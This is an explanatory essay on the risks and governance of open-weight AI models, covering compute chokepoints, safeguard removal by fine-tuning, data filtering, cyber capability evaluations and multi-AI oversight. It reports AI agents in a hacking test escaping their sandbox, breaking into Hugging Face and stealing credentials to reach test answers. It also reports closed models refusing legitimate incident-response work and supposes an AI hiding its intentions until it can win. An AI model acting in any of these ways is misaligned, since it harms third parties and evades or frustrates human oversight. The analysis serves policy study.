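At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 35 of them. Servers usually hold eight, so the model needs five servers, which leaves 400 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Rounding the weights to half a byte each usually lowers quality somewhat and halves the total to 1.4 terabytes, but that still takes 18 H100s, or 59 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Many large models use only some of their weights for each word, which reduces computing but saves little memory, because the next word may need different weights.

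A university or a medium-sized company could afford the hardware to run Kimi K3. Epoch AI puts the price of a rack with 72 newer Nvidia chips at about $3 million, and one such rack has several times the memory the model needs. Most others would have to rent the hardware.

People could also join their computers to run a model that none of them could run alone. This is slow with an ordinary language model, because it writes one token at a time and every token has to pass through all the machines. In a test by Toth and Oprisa with three machines connected over the internet, an ordinary design produced fewer than three tokens a second. BlockTrain produces a whole stretch of text in each pass, and its smaller models produced 260 to 380 tokens a second. Its largest, with 75.8 billion weights, produced 4.45. All these models had random weights, so the test measured only speed, not the quality of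 the text.

Running thousands of copies of an advanced model at once still takes a data centre. Kryś and colleagues conclude that governments can intervene at data centres even after a developer has published the model's weights.

### How far can governments still watch computing power?

For now, building a frontier model from scratch still requires giant data centres, which makes them a chokepoint. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, enough to power about 80,000 homes, and demand on that scale is hard to hide. This would change if Goertzel is right that AGI will not need such centres, but several less dramatic developments could weaken the chokepoint sooner.

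A developer could split up a training run to avoid attention. Suppose a law required cloud companies to report any customer who used 10^25 operations to train a model. A developer could divide the run into ten parts and run each on a different company's computers, so that no company saw more than 10^24. In ordinary training, the parts would have to exchange data constantly, which would be slow and easy to notice. With DiLoCo, they might do so only once or twice an hour. INTELLECT-1's machines worked for about 38 minutes between exchanges. Cloud companies could still detect such a scheme if they checked who their customers were and compared records, but Kryś and colleagues think work on such checks is moving too slowly. Split runs would also make it harder to verify an agreed pause.

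Epoch AI points out that rules enforced through large data centres can't cover models small enough for networks of volunteers to train, which at present means models like Covenant-72B. A network as large as Folding@home could use about forty times as much computing, and more efficient training methods would let any network train more capable models. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell to a third each year, then in a little over six years the network that trained Covenant-72B could train a model as capable as one that now takes a thousand times as much computing, even with no added chips.

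Starting from an open-weight model is much easier, because someone else has already paid for pretraining. Developers then improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing, and separate machines can do it with little communication. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way from an existing model of 32 billion weights. Later tests cited by Kryś and colleagues suggest that INTELLECT-2 performed worse than the model it started from. If the method improves, though, Alexander's careless developer would no longer need a supercomputer to build on this year's best open model, and each new release would give him a better starting point.

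A network with no central coordinator would also be much harder to shut down, because no one person or company could be ordered to stop it. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system yet worked without a central coordinator. Agora's 2026 run still depended on a single program to admit new machines and on services hosted by Pluralis to save its progress, so a government could have disrupted it by giving orders to one company.

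## Can a model be released safely if its copies cannot be recalled?

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to do most of the safety work on a capable model before releasing it. It can find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, or it can try to keep the model from learning dangerous things.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, monitor how they use the model, cut off those who break the rules, and run separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. When it finds a fault, it can change the model for everyone at once or withdraw it. None of this works on a copy running on somebody else's computer.

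Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it couldn't have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

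Most people lack the skill and hardware to remove the safeguards from the largest models by further training, but one capable group can do it and publish the result for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

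A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe to release usually loses less by waiting, because it can release the model later but can't recall copies that are already out. The exception is when the delay itself does harm, for example by keeping a useful tool from people who defend computer networks. How long a mistaken release matters depends on the danger. An old model that writes convincing scam emails adds little once newer ones are widely available, but help with making a pathogen stays dangerous until people have a defence against that pathogen.

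### Testing a model at its worst

Developers usually test the version of a model they plan to release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested what an attacker could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI made private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused harmful requests, and trained some to be as capable as possible in biology or in breaking into computers.

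OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for these tests. The first is whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a leading closed model that it had judged to be below High. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the rest. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and some 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, an open model. It did no better than o3 on any cybersecurity test, and neither model could break into the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety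 group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, and the company released it.

This was a much harder test than asking whether the released model refuses bad requests. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get more harmful capability out of the model than they did. On the other hand, they didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was.

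The test also can't make a model safer. The developer uses it to decide whether to publish, and if gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would have had little choice but to withhold the weights or start again. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace.

No one is required to run such a test, either. SecureBio took part in the testing, but OpenAI made the decision alone, by its own standards. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported testing it in this way before release. Practice may be improving. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing its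 weights.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Safeguards that developers add after training tend to hide what a model knows without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving the dangerous material out of the training text. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, some with filtered text and some with unfiltered text. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two words from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler filter passed some of these documents to a small AI model, which decided which ones to keep.

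The researchers then tested the models with biology questions that were harmless in themselves but related to weapons. On the harder version of this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no noticeable ability in other subjects. When the researchers trained them on the missing subject, the filtered models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

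Filtering did not stop models from answering correctly when a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. An additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can already find the right documents may not need much help from the model.

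Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. A model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any specialist knowledge, so removing a few documents makes little difference. Computer security is also harder to filter. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily separate the knowledge needed to attack a system from the knowledge needed to defend it.

Ten thousand steps of training is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues ran their training attack four times in about 17 hours on two chips, or 8.5 chip-hours per attack. At $5 per chip-hour, one attack would cost about $43. The attacker would also need suitable text, which is a more serious obstacle. The harmless biology collection they used, along with related collections and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to gather. A government could gather it much more easily than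 a lone amateur could.

Later researchers have tried similar methods on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and passages so that the model could still learn from the rest of each document. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical text, and trained the model to get worse at predicting such text while it learned everything else. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from proteins much as a chatbot learns from words, and left viral proteins out of the training data.

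| Study | Subject left out | Largest model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion weights | Resisted about 300 million tokens of further training |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion weights | Predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion weights | Took over 20 times as much further training text to undo as filtering alone |
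| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion weights | Further training restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing |

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues. Filtering was also more expensive to undo on larger models. Between the protein models of 650 million and 3 billion weights, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. At that rate, undoing the filtering on a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost about $75,000. Protein models are too different from chatbots for this to be a forecast, but the sum is far below the budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

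These filtered models are all much smaller than frontier models; Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the biggest of them. The closest evidence from a large model, gpt-oss, is discouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of its training text and roughly halved several collections of biology text, yet it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without cutting those collections. Halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it, so this result doesn't show that stricter filtering fails.

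Researchers also dispute why the strict method worked. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the 6.9-billion-weight models and argue that filtering may have added little or no resistance, because the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse under different test conditions. If they are right, filtering can still keep information out of a model at release, but developers can't count on it staying out.

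### How much harm does one more release add?

If developers can't make an open model safe in everyone's hands, they can ask how much harm its release would enable beyond what people can already do with closed models and older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk. For example, a model that can write scam emails adds little risk if criminals already have others that can.

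*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises how to estimate the risk that releasing a model would add. The analyst first describes a specific threat, then assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst next presents evidence of the added risk and considers how difficult it would be to defend against. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

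This prevents people from blaming an open model for information that is in every library. It can also show that two people who seem to disagree about open models are thinking of different threats. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to existing research on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to say how much open models added. That means neither side had established its case, not that the models were safe.

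OpenAI relied partly on marginal risk when it released gpt-oss, since another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. But each release changes the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose experts score models for dangerous ability, society can cope with scores up to 80, and the best open model scores 50. A rule lets developers release any model that scores at most 5 points above the best open one. If each release uses the full 5 points, the sixth will score 80 and the seventh 85, even though every developer followed the rule.

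The starting point also never falls, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. Wallace and colleagues warned about this themselves and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. In the example, that would mean refusing anything above 80, however small the latest step. Tse and colleagues would let such a limit rise as society's defences improve. Someone would still have to set the limit, though, and experts don't agree on how to measure the danger or the defences.

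Releasing an open model can add little risk at first and much more later. If an open model and a closed one give the same dangerous help today, the open one's marginal risk may be small. But the closed model's developer may repair it next month, while copies of the original open model will still be available.

### How much is the power to withdraw a model worth?

Supporters of open models reply that closed ones are harder to control than they look. Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that closed models can give much of the same written help as open ones through their online services, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own. He thinks the main obstacles to biological weapons are laboratory skill, materials and equipment, so governments should strengthen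 controls on those.

The safeguards on closed models do fail. Rathi and Radford note that people can find easy ways to get round them by wording requests cleverly. Spies may also steal the weights, and a competitor may distil the model. The developer can withdraw the model from its own customers, but it can't switch off a stolen or distilled copy.

The power to withdraw a model can still be useful when some copies are beyond recall. Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a model, and 90 of them depend on the developer's service while 10 have their own copies. Withdrawing the model stops the 90. That would end most of the harm if the groups were all committing fraud, but if they were all trying to start a pandemic, the remaining 10 could be enough to cause one. Theft also doesn't spread a model as widely as publication does, because a government that steals one has little reason to share it with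 criminals. Distillation could spread similar abilities further if whoever did it published the resulting model.

Frank's point about foreign models is strongest where a good substitute already exists. Banning an American model would then disadvantage its users but barely slow a criminal, who could download the substitute. The point is much weaker when a developer is deciding whether to publish the most capable open model in the world, because no foreign equivalent is available yet. His argument about laboratories and materials applies to biology but not to computer break-ins, which need little more than software and an internet connection.

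Closed developers therefore have temporary control over a new ability at the frontier. Alexander estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months, and Casper and colleagues report six to twelve. If either is right, withdrawing a closed model could keep the ability from most people for roughly that long. During that time the developer can repair a fault, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and others can prepare for anyone being able to download a similar model.

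## Do attackers or defenders gain more from wide access?

A few months' warning is useful only if defenders can act on it. Whether an increase in capability helps attackers or defenders more, known as the offence–defence balance, depends on the kind of attack.

Goertzel pointed out that whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how fast an attack does harm, whether anyone can trace it and whether the damage can be repaired, so a hacked computer is easier to cope with than a released virus. The cost of protection and the chance to practise matter too. A bank can send every customer an update that closes a hole at almost no cost per person, while a vaccine takes months or years to develop and every person needs a dose. Banks also learn from thousands of attempted thefts a year, while countries rarely get to practise against a pandemic. Some computer attacks also do irreparable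 harm, though. If an attack cuts a hospital off from its records, patients can die before the hospital restores the records from a backup.

### When both sides get better

Wide access strengthens both attackers and defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) worked out who benefits when both sides increase their efforts. In one of their examples, an attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

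They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and a defender finds D, both at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is:

S = A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the defender has probably missed nine of the attacker's ten. If better tools let each side find 50, the attacker has 25 that the defender missed. At 90 each, the number falls back to nine, and at 100 it reaches zero. Equal improvements therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

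AI that searches code for flaws helps both attackers and defenders in this way. Garfinkel and Dafoe call its short-term effect ambiguous but expect it to favour defence in the long run, provided that defenders can find most of the flaws in their software faster than programmers add new ones. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in today's software, so it is hard to say whether further improvements in these tools would now help attackers or defenders more.

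The formula assumes that the two sides' findings are independent. Automated tools may find many of the same flaws for both sides, which helps the defender. If both sides ran the same open model and it found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have none that the defender had missed. This is one of the better arguments for giving everyone the same tool, although an attacker who spent more on computing could still find extra flaws. The formula also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, but many owners took years to install the fix for Heartbleed.

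### When one attacker is enough

Counting flaws makes sense if each attack does limited damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that could cause a catastrophe in a single attack. He imagines a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that physics turned out this way.

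Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventive policing or global cooperation. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He assumes that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in ten million is like that, there are 800 of them in a population of eight billion, and a weapon that all 800 could make would be disastrous however decent everyone else was.

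If an AI model gave its users that kind of power, releasing it widely would be a terrible mistake even if it had a million well-meaning users for every malicious one. But Bostrom's story also gives little reason to rely on secrecy. When he imagines the US government banning nuclear physics, students work out the secret, employees leak it, and scientists abroad discover it independently. He thinks general protection against such inventions would require constant surveillance of the whole world, which brings back the danger of concentrated power.

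Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that planning around very unlikely extreme cases leads to bad policy.

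Other sceptics point to long-run records of deaths in war, which show no clear trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. Nuclear weapons, for example, made destruction much easier but may have made leaders more reluctant to fight. The lack of a trend is a fair reason to doubt that catastrophe is close, but almost all the records predate machines that could give expert help to anyone who asked.

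### How well can open models break into computers?

Computer security offers better evidence, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and measure how far it gets. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest called for ten or more years of experience.

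AISI also had the models carry out whole attacks in simulated networks. The main network, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. For each open model, AISI then looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

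The best open model in the study was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. On the simulated network it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

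Open models were also cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though DeepSeek got less far on average. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI considered its results from whole attacks weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warned that it could not predict from the study whether open models would match the big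 jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

Later tests give a partial answer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Moonshot's model by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which Z.AI launched in August, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports both sets of results. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* gives the exact counts from Anthropic's test.

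| Open model | Tester | Task | Result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI and CAISI | 32-step network attack | Step 11 on average | Step 28.5 on average for the best US models |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | 32-step network attack | Step 17 on average; finished one run in ten | As above |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full control | 0 | 20 on average for the best models |
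| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Develop working attacks on software flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | Multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, in a test that was not identical |

On Anthropic's test, an open model had almost caught up with Mythos Preview after about four months, while the other tests show a wide gap between open models and the best closed ones. Anthropic sells a competing product and didn't sign the July letter for open weights, so there is reason for some caution about its figures. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

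The gap may matter less than what an open model can do in absolute terms, because attackers only need a model good enough to break into their chosen target. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network. A dentist's office may not be safe from such a model, though a bank with a large security team might be for some time.

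It is less clear how much attackers already use open models. In *弓矢で機関銃には勝てない…一瞬でデータ流出するサイバー攻撃の脅威*, published by the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, an executive at Palo Alto Networks said that large incidents involving AI were rising sharply and that attackers were retraining freely available models as weapons. His company sells protection against such attacks, so his account is more a reason to collect better figures than evidence of how large the problem is.

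### Defenders first, or everyone at once?

Anthropic has let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, so that they can find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers have a model as good. AISI likewise describes the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare.

The earlier example shows how a head start would help defenders. Attackers and defenders each start by finding 10 of 100 flaws, which leaves nine that attackers can use. If a new model lets both sides find 50, that number rises to 25. If only the defenders get the model, it falls to five. By the time attackers can also find 50, the defenders may have found 90, in which case the number would still be five and would not have risen to 25.

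Early access directly helps only the defenders who get it. An organisation without it knows about only 10 of its flaws when the attackers know about 50, which leaves 45 for them to use. It would have been better off if everyone had received the model at the same time. When the selected organisations make widely used software, their repairs reach other people as ordinary updates, but those updates don't fix a booking system that a local contractor wrote for a hospital.

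Andrei Kucharavy, who leads security for the Swiss open-source model Apertus, says in Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* that open models could correct this imbalance. Apertus can already identify flaws, suggest repairs and analyse records of an attack, although he says it still has considerable limitations.

Developers of open models can give defenders a head start too. Z.AI let security partners examine GLM-5.3 early and delayed its release by two weeks for extra safety testing. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to search code for flaws. A few weeks may be enough for the makers of a web browser, which updates itself, but not for the owners of factory or hospital equipment that is hard to replace. If repairs take longer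 than expected, a closed developer can extend the head start, but an open developer can't once the weights are out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open models often cite a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and had switched off the programs that normally block it. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an intermediary server.

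The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in by uploading a dataset that made the company's computers run their code. They then stole passwords and keys and moved through its internal systems. They got parts of three sets of answers, but Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) notes that these belonged to a different test.

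Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, using AI that sorted its security alerts, but it could have been quicker. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the system underrated the alerts' severity during the attack, so nobody connected them. OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some stolen credentials cancelled, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that its own agents were the attackers.

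To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the records to anyone else. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

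The case shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders while they respond to an attack. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, because the attackers were closed models whose developer had removed their safeguards. Help Net Security concludes that effective defence would have been impossible without a model free of such safeguards, but Hugging Face's own account suggests that the investigation would only have been slower.

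Hugging Face also did not need an open model as capable as the ones that attacked it. GLM-5.2 is some months behind the frontier and much worse at hacking than the best American models, but it could analyse the traces the attacking models left. For this kind of work, that weakens the claim in the July letter for open weights that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities". A stronger model does have the advantage in finding flaws before an attacker does.

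A closed developer could also solve the problem by checking who is asking for help. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* recommends this kind of controlled access over removing the safeguards, since attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders. But a company has to apply before it needs the help, and the developer can still refuse. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

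Some of the best protection depends little on who has which model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that the agents acted with new speed and independence but used familiar techniques. Short-lived passwords and better isolation of the computers that process uploads would have made their work harder.

Nvidia used the Hugging Face case to launch an alliance for open security tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that where attackers have a strong natural advantage, open release could just as easily help them more than defenders. He wants developers to test each model rigorously before release to find out which side it would help more. A strong natural advantage for attackers is a better description of biology than of the Hugging Face case.

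### Why biology is harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on defenders being able to cover nearly every weak point, and on a covered point being safe. They left attacks with pathogens for later research, but both conditions look doubtful there. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works. Even after identifying the viruses someone could make, scientists would need a separate vaccine or treatment for many of them, and most people would have to receive each one.

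So far, the evidence that AI knows biology is stronger than the evidence that it helps amateurs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched experts with doctorates on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024, and now beat them by up to 60%. But in a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026, AI made little difference to novices in a laboratory. The 153 participants attempted a series of biology tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

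The two groups were nearly equal in size, so those percentages mean about four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A difference of one person doesn't suggest that AI made the novices worse, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. But the result does make a very large benefit from those models unlikely. Handling cells and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong take practice, which written advice can't fully replace.

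The models in the trial are now more than a year old. If open models in biology trail closed ones by about as much as they do in other fields, anyone could download a similar model by the first half of 2026. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about open models of that period, but it provides little evidence about those of late 2026 and none about trained biologists who use AI.

There is also some evidence that people are trying to misuse AI. Anthropic revealed in 2026 that it had banned and reported users who had worked with Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because its models run on a system it oversees. We don't know from the disclosure how dangerous those users were or how many others the company missed.

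Some protections would work whichever model an attacker used. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines, and that some laboratories should check their staff's backgrounds. Wide release would be less dangerous if these measures were already in place.

### Would a small disaster come before a large one?

Alexander prefers to wait until open models do serious harm because, he writes on Astral Codex Ten, people hate paying to prevent a disaster and then overreact once one has happened. He expects that if criminals use open models to steal billions of dollars, governments will ban such models long before the internet collapses.

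He applies the same reasoning to biology. Most terrorists who have tried biological weapons were bad at it, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax letter attack that would have killed one person will then kill two, and the government will panic and ban everything.

Alexander also gives the strongest counterargument, which is that attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no attack while the danger grows from small to large. As a rough calculation, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. If attacks came at random about once a year, the chance of seeing none in those three years would be only 5%. If they came about once every five years,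 the chance would be 55%, and the first warning might well be a catastrophic attack. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will be enough to alarm governments.

People would also have to recognise the warning. Investigators can ask a closed developer what a suspect typed, but someone who used an open model at home may leave no record that AI was involved. Even if people find out that it was, they may not draw the conclusion Alexander expects. He lists the Hugging Face break-in among the events that support his theory, yet within two weeks many of the largest technology companies were citing such attacks as a reason to keep open models legal.

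The ban would also have to work, and it would only stop new releases in the countries that adopted it. People could still use models they had already downloaded. Waiting is therefore reasonably safe if the first disaster involves a model much weaker than one that could cause a catastrophe, and if China, where companies make the best open models, reacts as the United States does. Waiting is a reasonable risk for hacking, because attacks happen every day and victims can usually recover. It is much riskier for biology, because the warning attack might not come in time.

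Alexander doesn't extend the argument to an AI that is trying to take power for itself. He expects such a system to hide its intentions until it is sure of winning, so there would be no small disaster to learn from.

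## Would many AI systems check one another, or multiply the risk of losing control?

Loss of control means that an AI pursues aims nobody wants it to have and people can't stop it. Alexander expects such an AI to hide its intentions from people, but it might find it harder to hide them from other AIs. A large part of the case for decentralised rollout is the hope that if many AI systems exist, the others would catch one that goes wrong. But each extra system could also go wrong itself.

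### The case for many systems

Naam's *two ai futures to choose from* contrasts two visions of a safe future. In the first, Singleton, trustworthy people build a single, extremely powerful AI and design it to be safe. In the second, Plural, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs, and safety comes from the checks and balances among them. Singleton's weakness is that no independent system exists to detect a flaw in its design or limit the damage.

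In his November 2026 interview, Naam said he would like developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Different designs may fail in different ways, so one company's model could detect a fault that another's misses. Rivals also have a commercial reason to expose one another's failures, and if one model fails badly, its users can switch to another. Naam doesn't think these benefits require thousands of systems. He considers competition among several closed laboratories much less risky than having only one, and sees open weights as a further improvement.

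The science writer Matt Ridley makes a similar argument from ecology, in a talk reported in Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*. He argues that viruses and great white sharks kill people but never take over because other species keep them in check, and he expects many "species" of AI to check one another in the same way. Ecology is less reassuring than he suggests, because one species, ours, became far more intelligent than its rivals, spread to every continent and wiped out many other species.

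In a debate with Shapira, *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Craig Kaplan, who has built intelligent systems since the 1980s, estimates a 10% risk of extinction from AI. He thinks networks of AIs that check each other's work could bring it below 0.01%. If the checks are independent and each checker misses one failure in ten, three checkers will all miss only one in a thousand, which would reduce the risk a thousandfold. But if one failure in a hundred falls in a blind spot that every checker shares, the risk can't drop below 0.1%, ten times Kaplan's target, however many checkers he adds.

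### Each project as another draw

Critics of Forethought's tentative preference for several projects argue that more projects mean more chances of disaster. They picture each project drawing once from an urn of possible AIs, some safe and some dangerous. If attack is much easier than defence, one dangerous AI might kill or overpower everybody, even if another project had built a safe one three months earlier.

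Suppose each project has a probability p of losing control of its AI with catastrophic results, and the projects succeed or fail independently. With n projects, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses an invented risk of 2% for each project and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption | 1 project | 5 projects | 50 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 2% | 9.6% | 64% |
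| Half of each project's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 2% | 5.9% | 40% |
| All the risk comes from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Failures are independent, and other projects' AIs contain nine in ten | 2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

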